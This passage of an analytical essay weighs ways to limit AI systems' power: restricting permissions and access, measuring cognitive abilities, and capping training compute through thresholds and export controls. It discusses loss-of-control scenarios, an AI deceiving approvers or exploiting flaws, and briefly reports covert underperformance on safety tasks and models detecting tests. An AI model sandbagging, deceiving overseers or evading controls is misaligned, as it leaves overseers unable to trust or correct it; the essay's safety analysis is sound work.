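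That comparison is not entirely fair to checkpoints, because it sets a drastic fall in intelligence, from 0.9 to 0.1, against a checkpoint delay of arbitrary length. The extra 41 units correspond to about two checkpoint tests per run, so raising the delay at each from 20 units to just under 40 would have matched the effect of the fall in intelligence. Luuk's checkpoints also delay everyone but never refuse anyone, whereas a real bank, for example, can reject a transfer however long the customer is willing to wait.

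The evidence about knowledge is weaker. Luuk argues that scenarios take longer when the system starts with 10% of the knowledge, even if it is superintelligent. But one of these, the digital scenario without checkpoints, took the superintelligent system only 10.5 units of time, less than either scenario in which it started with 70%. The low-knowledge scenarios that did take longer also had checkpoints, slow tests or both. Luuk reports that less knowledge also meant more time in a separate comparison that changed only the starting knowledge, but does not give the figures, and the systems ended at different levels of performance.

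The model also contains only one system at a time, so it leaves out competition and cooperation, and cooperation could matter more than individual intelligence. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out that if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get many people to work together, and he expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means. A reader replied that this should not reassure anyone, because a single AI can already copy itself and share its memories.

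The formula for M gives a rough estimate of what running many copies of a system might achieve. If one idea in a hundred works, a regular system succeeds in 10.9% of its tests. Twenty copies testing different ideas would have about a 90% chance of at least one success per round, the same as a single superintelligent system. This assumes that the copies choose independently, which copies of the same model may not do. If they did choose independently, restricting the intelligence of each copy would achieve little without also restricting how many could run and what they could test. Luuk makes a similar point about laboratories, where running many experiments at once takes permission and resources, which count as control.

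### Digital domains, persuasion and limits on intelligence

Luuk's argument about slow experiments does not apply when the whole route to harm is digital. A system looking for a software weakness can test thousands of ideas in the time a single laboratory step takes. Luuk accepts this exception and concludes that control matters even more in these cases, because it is the only remaining source of delay. Luuk recommends putting "physics in the loop," for example by requiring a person to turn a physical key, or a second person to approve a transfer through a separate channel. Luuk concedes that without such a safeguard, a machine-speed payment or a change to a company's cloud servers could be complete before anyone reacts.

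A system might also talk the people who control access into granting it. Luuk replies that well-designed institutions do not let one conversation decide anything important. If the system has a 20% chance of deceiving each of two bakery managers, and those chances are independent, it has only a 4% chance of getting both approvals. But the chances may not be independent. If both managers look at the same forged invoice, the second approval may add little protection, so Luuk's advice to verify identity independently is as important as the number of people who must approve.

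A more sweeping objection is that every complex system has some flaw that gives access to everything, and a superintelligence will find it. Luuk agrees that if this were true, restricting control would be futile and only giving AI systems good goals would help. But an AI can exploit a flaw only if it finds it, has the necessary information and access, and acts before defenders respond. Whether it can do so at a particular bank or power station depends on how the place was built, and cannot be deduced from the AI's superintelligence alone.

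Luuk accepts that lowering intelligence slows the simulated systems in every scenario, but still argues against it as a safeguard. In a fast takeoff, no operator can lower a running system's intelligence as quickly as it improves itself, so containment has to be in place beforehand. In a slow takeoff, restrictions on control and knowledge also have time to work. Limiting intelligence would make systems less useful, and it would not stop them from causing harm through known procedures or through control alone.

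The argument about a fast takeoff works against emergency limits on a running system, but not against limits that developers set in advance. Training a weaker model, for example, is no harder to do beforehand than building containment. The argument about a slow takeoff shows only that restrictions on control would also have time to work, not that they would work better. The point about known procedures is stronger, because a weaker model may still be able to follow a dangerous recipe if it can read the recipe and operate the equipment.

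### Restricting access because capabilities are hard to measure

Another argument for restricting access does not depend on slow experiments. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, recommend it in *The Loss of Control Playbook* because nobody knows exactly which capabilities to restrict. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They think a method based on capabilities would be ideal, but found no consensus on which capabilities a system needs to cause a loss of control, which smaller skills make them up, or how much of each is too much. For example, researchers disagree about whether a system that tries to survive without human help must be able to copy itself to be dangerous.

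Developers' capability thresholds also differed. Anthropic had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of one of its entry-level remote researchers, while Google DeepMind's was based on how much a model had sped up AI development, so a model could cross one without crossing the other. Stix and colleagues add that such thresholds usually cover capabilities one at a time, although several moderate capabilities together might be enough to cause harm.

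They therefore focus on three things outside the model. The deployment context is where and for what purpose an organization uses the system. A military system that transcribes old documents is much less worrying than one that helps choose targets. Affordances are the resources and opportunities available to the system, such as an email account. Permissions are what it may do with them. For example, a system might have access to a social media site but permission only to read posts.

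Stix and colleagues advise organizations to ask whether each affordance is necessary for the task, consider everything it could enable, and grant only the permissions the task requires. They class critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development as high-stakes contexts. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards.

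The rule about permissions is known in computer security as the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described in 1975. For example, a baker's assistant who needs flour gets a key to the pantry but not to the safe. The baker doesn't have to determine whether the assistant is a skilled criminal, which is useful because skilled criminals tend to hide it.

Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, show how an organization might apply the principle. In their example, an AI assistant at an intelligence agency has eleven pages of handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing, and only some of the lines are marked with a classification. An analyst cleared only for secret material asks for a summary. The assistant should propose classifications for the unmarked lines,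 send the proposals to a human for review, and leave those lines out of the summary for now. One wrong response would be to silently mark all of those lines as unclassified, which could give the analyst top-secret information.

Pistillo and colleagues list ten permissions that the assistant might have, then remove the two that only the wrong responses need: editing the notes to add classifications, and summarizing lines that have none. The assistant can still read the notes, propose classifications and summarize lines that already have them. It needs no retraining, and the analyst goes without some information only until a person has reviewed it. Making the assistant worse at reasoning would be a much greater loss.

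The example is only an illustration, though, and assumes that someone can enforce the two restrictions. It also identifies dangerous permissions from mistakes on a test, so it cannot find those that are dangerous only in situations the test left out. Least privilege is easiest to apply when an organization can describe a task in advance. It is much harder to apply to an assistant that handles whatever comes up, because such an assistant might eventually need almost any permission.

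### Separating intelligence from power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favor limits outside the model, but their reason comes from the history of technology. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that debates about superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools.

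This is almost the reverse of Yudkowsky's argument that tanks are products of intelligence, but the two are compatible. Yudkowsky compares humans with other animals, while Narayanan and Kapoor compare modern humans with earlier ones. Together, the comparisons suggest that intelligence and tools are both necessary, but they don't suggest that either is better to restrict.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a loss of control in which AI systems first gain power as their capabilities grow, and that power then escapes human control. In their account, people who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they focus on giving powerful systems good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor are pessimistic about instilling good goals and would rather stop capable systems from gaining power. They recommend least privilege, audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when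 it crosses a safety limit, and designs that let people reverse a system's actions.

Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many limits on a system's power are outside it, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. A more persuasive model might still talk people into lifting such limits, but Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that some tests of AI persuasion asked participants only to state a belief or give a £20 bonus to charity, which is weak evidence of whether a system could persuade someone to do something dangerous. This criticism is fair, but it also leaves their own prediction with little evidence.

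*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, questions whether restrictions on capabilities can last. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the paper argues that AI has no comparable bottleneck because the main techniques are widely known and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. It favors protecting the steps that come after someone has a capable model, for example by fixing software weaknesses and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These protections work against people with or without AI. Much work remains, however, since a hospital with old software gains nothing from a safeguard that only banks have installed.

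### Commercial pressure to widen permissions

Companies can widen permissions as easily as they can narrow them. Stix and colleagues expect even organizations that start out careful to gradually give AI systems more access, because access makes the systems more valuable. In its summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Apollo Research warns that this may erode the playbook's own safeguards. The added access could eventually lead to a "state of vulnerability," in which a system has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control, and a single malfunction could start one. Luuk also expects companies to want systems with many powers and few approval delays.

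Approval rules can weaken even if nobody repeals them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that requiring a person to approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation. Either the person starts approving everything without reading it, or a competitor with fewer checks wins the business. This is a problem for Luuk's advice to require explicit approval for anything an AI system does on its own. A manager may read every payment when approving three a day, but not when approving three thousand. It is probably better to reserve approvals for a few important actions and use automatic limits for the rest.

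Narayanan and Kapoor are nonetheless more optimistic about markets, because they expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be profitable. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, became the leader in safety, while Cruise lost its license after a more aggressive rollout and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety helped cause commercial success, partly because regulators could revoke licenses.

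But a car crash happens on a public street, where police, reporters and regulators can see it. An office assistant with too many permissions may cause no visible harm for years while looking more useful than its competitors. The company that uses it would face little market penalty until something goes wrong. Luuk proposes that governments require audits of what AI systems with access to infrastructure can do. These audits would help because auditors could compare a system's permissions with the ones its work requires before an accident happens.

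## Tests that try to measure cognitive abilities one by one

Researchers have to infer a model's cognitive abilities from how it performs, because these abilities, unlike permissions, are not written down anywhere. Cognitive abilities can give early warning only if researchers can infer them before anyone uses the model for harm, and in enough detail to tell a worrying mix of abilities from a harmless one.

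### Mapping abilities to harms

*A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities* proposes starting with a list of possible risks and a list of 15 to 50 cognitive abilities. Analysts would then ask which risks each combination of abilities could enable, regardless of the knowledge or physical capabilities that went with it. They could also start from a risk and work backward, but the author thinks this would tempt them to justify what they already believe.

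The number of combinations of abilities is a serious problem. Fifty abilities form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples. Since each ability can be present or absent, there are 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, or about 10¹⁵. Checking them at one per second would take about 36 million years. Fifteen abilities give only 32,768 combinations, which one person could check in about 14 working weeks at one minute each. But abilities also come in degrees, and 18 abilities with six levels each give about 10¹⁴ combinations.

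The author suggests using a dedicated team, AI tools or crowdsourcing, and starting with the most serious risks, but accepts that the analysis may still be intractable. Some shortcuts would help. For example, if two abilities are enough for a certain fraud, and extra abilities never make it harder, analysts could skip every larger combination that contains both. This would settle a quarter of all combinations for that fraud.

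However, it is hard to establish that two abilities are enough for the fraud, because it also needs knowledge and access, which the map leaves out. Good planning, for example, helps a burglar much more if he has the alarm code. The risk assessment method of Wisakanto and colleagues includes domain knowledge and access, and traces paths from a system's features to harms and from harms back to features. The post contains no finished map, so it does not show how many routes to harm need any particular ability.

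### Scoring tasks and models on the same scales

A map would also need a way to measure each ability. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as constructs, which testers infer rather than observe. But most tasks draw on several abilities at once, so testers cannot tell from a low score which ability was missing.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) scored the questions as well as the models. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover branches of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. For example, a question might ask where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while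 Sally was out. It could score 4 for working out what other people believe and 0 for arithmetic.

OpenAI's GPT-4o model rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all 18 scales. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, averaging 0.86 where 1 is a perfect match. Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 language models. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it has an even chance of answering correctly, counting only questions that demand no higher level on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

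Adding harder questions to the test would lower a model's average mark but should leave its ability score about the same. This stability makes ability scores useful for setting safety thresholds, because ordinary test scores depend heavily on the choice of questions. Microsoft's research summary *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a more demanding one. A rule that applied to any model scoring above 80% on a reasoning test would therefore also need to specify the test's difficulty.

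The profiles partly separate cognition from knowledge. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size. Scores for reasoning, abstraction and understanding other minds rose in models trained to write out their reasoning before answering, including some small ones. A limit on size might therefore restrict what models know more than how well they reason. The result for understanding other minds rests on only about 300 questions. If it holds, training a model to be better at logic may also make it better at predicting what people believe, which is useful for deceiving them.

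### How well the scales predict success

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the demand scores could predict which questions a model would get right. For each model, they trained a simple statistical predictor on the demand scores and the model's past results. They compared this predictor with a language model they had trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions.

The table gives each predictor's AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen success as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The averages give more weight to stronger models, and o1 was the strongest model in the study.

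| Questions to predict | Demand scores, average | Language model, average | Demand scores, o1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The demand scores did better than the text-based predictor on unfamiliar material, which is where a warning system would need them. But accuracy fell most for reasoning models such as o1, which most need monitoring. Microsoft reports about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure closely matches their AUROC scores on familiar tasks, 0.88 and 0.87, so it may measure how well the method ranks questions rather than the share of predictions that were correct.

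The predictors need a model's results first, so they can show that an existing model will probably succeed at a new task, but not that next year's model will. The question set is also too easy for current systems. It contains few questions at level 5, and o1 answered 84% of the set correctly. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of scales for harder questions. They also acknowledge that few of their tasks involve acting over many steps. None of the eleven cognitive scales specifically measures planning, which many routes to harm would require.

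### Profiles that compare AI with people

Other profiles use human abilities as the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten components from a leading theory of human intelligence and gives each 10% of the total score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the resulting profile as "jagged" because the systems tested in 2024 and 2025 did well on knowledge but had serious deficits in long-term memory.

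A system's scores on individual components are more informative about risk than its total score. A system that scores 100% on nine components and zero on memory gets 90% overall, as does one that scores 90% on everything. If a long fraud requires remembering what each victim was told, only the second system could carry it out. The first could suddenly become dangerous if someone gave it a database as a memory, and this risk would be hard to see from its total score.

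Google DeepMind's framework also has ten abilities, including perception, attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose using it to compare AI systems with a representative sample of people on the same tasks. So far this is more a plan for measurement than a set of results. In the company's announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) noted a lack of tools for testing general intelligence and launched a public competition to build some.

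The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, took a broader approach with its AI Capability Indicators, which cover physical as well as cognitive skills. The nine five-level scales include language, problem solving, social interaction, manipulation and robotic intelligence. Experts based the ratings on existing tests and used their own judgment where there were none, especially at the higher levels. The OECD finalized the first ratings in November 2024 and planned its first update for early 2026. AI has improved a lot since November 2024, so a warning system would need updates far more often. The ratings also describe the state of the art, whereas a regulator usually has to decide about a particular model.

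The OECD has since used the indicators to compare AI's abilities with what different occupations require, as described in Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. This is much like the mapping the LessWrong post proposes, but for jobs. It suggests that such maps are feasible when someone has already described the requirements. Governments and employers have spent decades describing what accountants do, but no one has a comparable catalogue of what each kind of attack requires.

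### Whether one general factor explains the scores

Separate scores are less useful if every ability rises and falls with the others. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Statisticians can summarize this pattern with a single general factor, which typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

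This pattern is often even stronger in AI models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% among 156 models on ten tests. Epoch AI, an AI research organization, found about half in its analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

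Part of this agreement comes from comparing models of very different ages. Older models are worse at nearly everything, so any two tests will tend to rank models in the same order. Similarly, among children aged five to fifteen, the taller ones tend to know more words, but only because they are older. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 even between tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, but warned that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations.

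Krakauer also found that, on four tests, the general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. This might mean that abilities are becoming less correlated, but the later group had only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm it.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspected that the general factor was partly a stand-in for model size. In a standard analysis of 19 kinds of task, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common. Kearns then built a model in which size affects abilities, and abilities affect scores along an S-shaped curve. In this model, three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% instead. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split, so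 the change seems to come from the curve. Removing the effect of size did lower the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the tendency for abilities to go together, but a fairly strong tendency remains.

### Whether developers could remove one ability alone

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, and a developer can only raise or lower it. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but they improve together because customers want models that do everything and developers pay to improve each ability.

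The difference matters to anyone who wants to weaken a dangerous ability and keep the rest. In the deep world, a developer who weakened a model's ability to plan attacks would also weaken its ability to plan hospital schedules. In the contingent world, the developer might skip the training for the dangerous ability. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds, so a general factor does not prove that abilities are inseparable.

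Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a weaker second factor, which it called "Claudiness." Anthropic's Claude models did relatively well at multistep computer work but less well at vision and advanced mathematics, apparently because Anthropic had concentrated on coding. Zhou and colleagues' results fit neither extreme, because reasoning training improved several abilities together while knowledge depended more on model size. An experiment that weakened one ability and measured all the others would provide better evidence, but none of these studies included one.

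However, a general factor would make the LessWrong post's map more manageable. If every model gained the same 50 abilities in the same order, only 51 combinations would occur, including having no abilities. Analysts could then concentrate on combinations that models already have or are close to having. The jagged profiles show that models do not follow such an order exactly. The exceptions matter most when a model's weakness in one ability is the only thing preventing a harm.

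Monitoring general ability would be even simpler, but a single score cannot show whether a model is dangerous or just good at its intended tasks. Every leading model would eventually exceed any threshold set on that score.

### Comparison with tests of dangerous tasks

AI companies' safety frameworks rely mainly on tests of dangerous tasks, such as finding software weaknesses or solving problems in a virology laboratory. These tests are closer to actual misuse than tests of single abilities, because they measure cognition and knowledge together, as an attacker would use them. Evaluators also don't have to work out in advance which abilities a task requires. Some tests let the model use tools, which can substitute for abilities it lacks.

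Their disadvantage is that they may give little warning. A model can fail a difficult test completely until shortly before it starts to pass, which may leave its developer only weeks to prepare. Testers can get earlier warning by breaking the task into easier steps, but deciding which steps matter brings back part of the mapping problem.

Suppose an attack requires level 5 reasoning and level 4 chemistry, and a model has level 3 reasoning and level 4 chemistry. A test of the whole attack would show only that the model fails, while a profile of its separate abilities would show that reasoning is the bottleneck. If the developer's next two models scored 3.8 and 4.6 for reasoning, the developer would have good reason to prepare before the following model arrives. A forecast based on these scores would be too optimistic if a model could make up for weak reasoning by trying thousands of ideas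 or by passing the hard part to another program.

Neither Zhou and colleagues nor the other profile studies report whether ability profiles predict scores on dangerous tasks, so there is no direct evidence that they do. Researchers could check this fairly easily by scoring existing tests of hacking or virology on the 18 scales, keeping those tests out of the predictor's training data, and measuring how well it predicts models' results on them. The closest existing evidence is the result for new benchmarks, where the AUROC for o1 was 0.71. This means that, given one question o1 answered correctly and one it didn't, the predictor ranked them in the wrong order 29% of the time. That is accurate enough to help choose which dangerous tasks to test first, but not to justify skipping the tests.

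### What tests can miss

Both kinds of test measure performance, which can understate ability, as OpenAI (November 2026) reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Success on a hard new problem is therefore stronger evidence of ability than failure is of inability. A model may fail only because the testers used the wrong instructions or tools, or because it did not do its best.

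Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity while it runs. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor deployed models, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

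These monitors may reveal a plan that is missing from a model's answer, which no test score can. But they show what a model is processing at the time, not everything it could do, so ability tests are still needed. The monitors also require access to the model's internal activity, so a regulator would need the developer's cooperation to use them on a closed model. Anyone running an open-weight model privately could leave them out.

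## The record of rules that limit computing power

A legal limit on reasoning requires something measurable, and test scores are unreliable because they depend on the questions and on whether a model performs as well as it can. Models may also detect that they are being tested. METR's *Notes*, a page of research updates from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a November 2026 study of 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because the test environment looked fake.

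Hardware is easier to inspect. The H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022, performs at most about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, and perhaps 40% of that while training a model. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. A run that large is hard to hide, because the chips alone would draw about 22 megawatts and cost about $140 million to rent at $2 an hour each. The physicist Anthony Aguirre adds in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that only a handful of companies make specialized AI chips, so governments could enforce rules through the existing supply chain.

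The most developed limit on AI cognition is therefore a limit on physical hardware, which restricts cognition indirectly. AI developers have responded by getting more capability out of each chip, renting chips in other countries, and training models on the outputs of other developers' models.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

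None of these laws forbids training a model above the threshold, so they monitor cognition rather than restrict it. The heaviest duties can also depend on revenue as well as the number of operations. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that, starting in January 2027, the New York law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A well-funded startup with little revenue could train a model above the threshold without taking on those duties.

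California counts the computing power used in later rounds of training toward the total, but not the computing power used to run the finished model, whether to reason about a question or to run thousands of copies. A training threshold is therefore a poor indicator of how much reasoning a model will eventually do.

### Export controls, from shipped chips to rented ones

Export controls restrict cognition, at least for companies in certain countries. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been tightening limits on sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though with several reversals. Over the same period, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this to an October 2023 rule that banned exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters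 in China. The rule did not specify whether renting out time on a chip counted, so Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently still rent digital access to them.

The United States then both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would deny licenses to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began reviewing applications case by case (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported BIS guidance allowing genuine data center operators who otherwise followed the rules to keep using their chips "until further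 notice."

BIS (2026) announced the new rule on November 19, 2026, describing it as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center, wherever it is, that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau, China or other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation.

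An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At the training speed assumed above, that many would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and about ten years to perform 10²⁶. They could therefore handle ordinary business computing and small models, but could not train a leading model fast enough to compete. A customer cannot easily avoid the threshold by splitting one large job between sites, because data centers that share work over a network count as one.

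BIS also tried to close some less obvious gaps. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already abroad can come under the rule if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies, and that BIS expects exporters to obtain records of a data center's checks on its customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers remote access that someone else uses to train models for the restricted companies.

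It is less clear how long the rule will last. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise that computing services fell outside its regulations, and had urged Congress to pass a law covering remote access. A company that challenged the rule in court could cite both facts. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited the rentals. The November rule also formally removed the control category for model weights, which the chips produce and which are far easier to move than a data center.

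### Effects on Chinese developers

The most specific evidence that the controls work is a forecast from the Chinese developer Moonshot. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might arrive around the middle of 2027. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* carried their account, and one source said computing capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall.

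This is useful evidence because Moonshot has to plan around its own supply of chips. But the sources are unnamed, and they made the forecast within days of the rule taking effect. The forecast also assumes a complete cutoff, but data centers that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license, and BIS may grant some. Moonshot is also more exposed than most of its rivals because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers.

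Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, is behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers). One source told Reuters that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027, but blamed part of the existing delay on American companies' efforts to prevent distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the efforts against distillation to slow smaller updates first, and the chip rule to do more damage to the large training runs behind flagship models. Because both are happening at once, nobody can yet say how much of any delay comes from the chip rule.

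Distillation weakens limits on computing power because the weaker model benefits from the computing another developer used to train a stronger one. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model owed its performance to distillation. Counting chips would not reveal distillation, since it consists largely of asking the stronger model questions through ordinary accounts. The companies that run the stronger models have to detect it and close the accounts, so here a limit on cognition depends on controlling digital access.

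Chinese developers have other substitutes. Z.AI says that a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Several companies are working with Huawei's Ascend chips, although Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that China still struggles to supply enough computing power for training. He considers 2027 the critical year for finding out whether domestic chips can sustain long training runs.

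The distance between Chinese or open-weight models and the leading models gives a rough measure of the combined effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind in September 2026, that Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between two particular models, and that the lag could reach nine months. If it does, the restrictions will have had a real effect. Nine months may be long enough for a bank to fix newly discovered weaknesses in its software, but it doesn't help a plan that depends on a dangerous ability staying rare.

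### How a fixed threshold loses meaning

As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold restricts AI abilities less, even if everyone obeys it. Suppose that better training methods double efficiency every year (a rate invented for illustration), so that any given ability takes half as many operations as it did a year earlier. After *t* years, a run of C operations achieves what would have taken C × 2ᵗ operations when the law passed. The table shows the result for a threshold of 10²⁶.

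| Years since the law passed | Operations needed to match a model at the original threshold | H100s needed for 90 days | What a run just under the threshold is worth, in original operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 8,000 | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 6 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 500 | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |

After about 3.3 years, a developer could use fewer than 10²⁵ operations to reproduce the model that first worried legislators, and so fall below the European threshold as well. Legislators could halve the threshold every year to keep up. But by the sixth year they would be monitoring everyone who can obtain 500 chips for a few months, including many universities and ordinary businesses, and the rule would have lost much of what made hardware a convenient target.

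The table may exaggerate how quickly small developers catch up, because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a technique, also with invented numbers, that makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. If four years of progress made only the largest runs 16 times as efficient, and a run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations four times as efficient, that smaller run would be equivalent to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations at the original efficiency, a quarter of the threshold.

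A fixed threshold can also become too strict. If companies train on more chips every year, models far from the frontier will eventually pass 10²⁶. A law meant for only the few most advanced models would then cover too many. The same threshold would cover too few if the law was meant for every model above a certain level of danger.

Recent data suggest that training is improving quickly, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from efficiency. The relevant measure is pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and loss measures how badly it predicts. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of 37%. A later model began producing groundbreaking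 mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to 47%.

Using these figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated for METR that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

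Loss falls when a company uses more chips or uses them more efficiently, but only efficiency gains weaken a threshold. OpenAI attributes the steep drop mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation. LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and a backlog of computing power in a few months. If so, the drop is partly a one-time catch-up, and the new rate may not last. The data are consistent with rapid efficiency gains, but they are not enough to calculate the doubling time needed for the table.

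### Limits on loss instead of computing power

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures to argue for a different kind of limit. Developers would agree not to go past a set level of loss, together with other measurements, until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Unlike a threshold on operations, this limit would not weaken as training became more efficient, because it would apply however few chips a developer used to reach the agreed loss.

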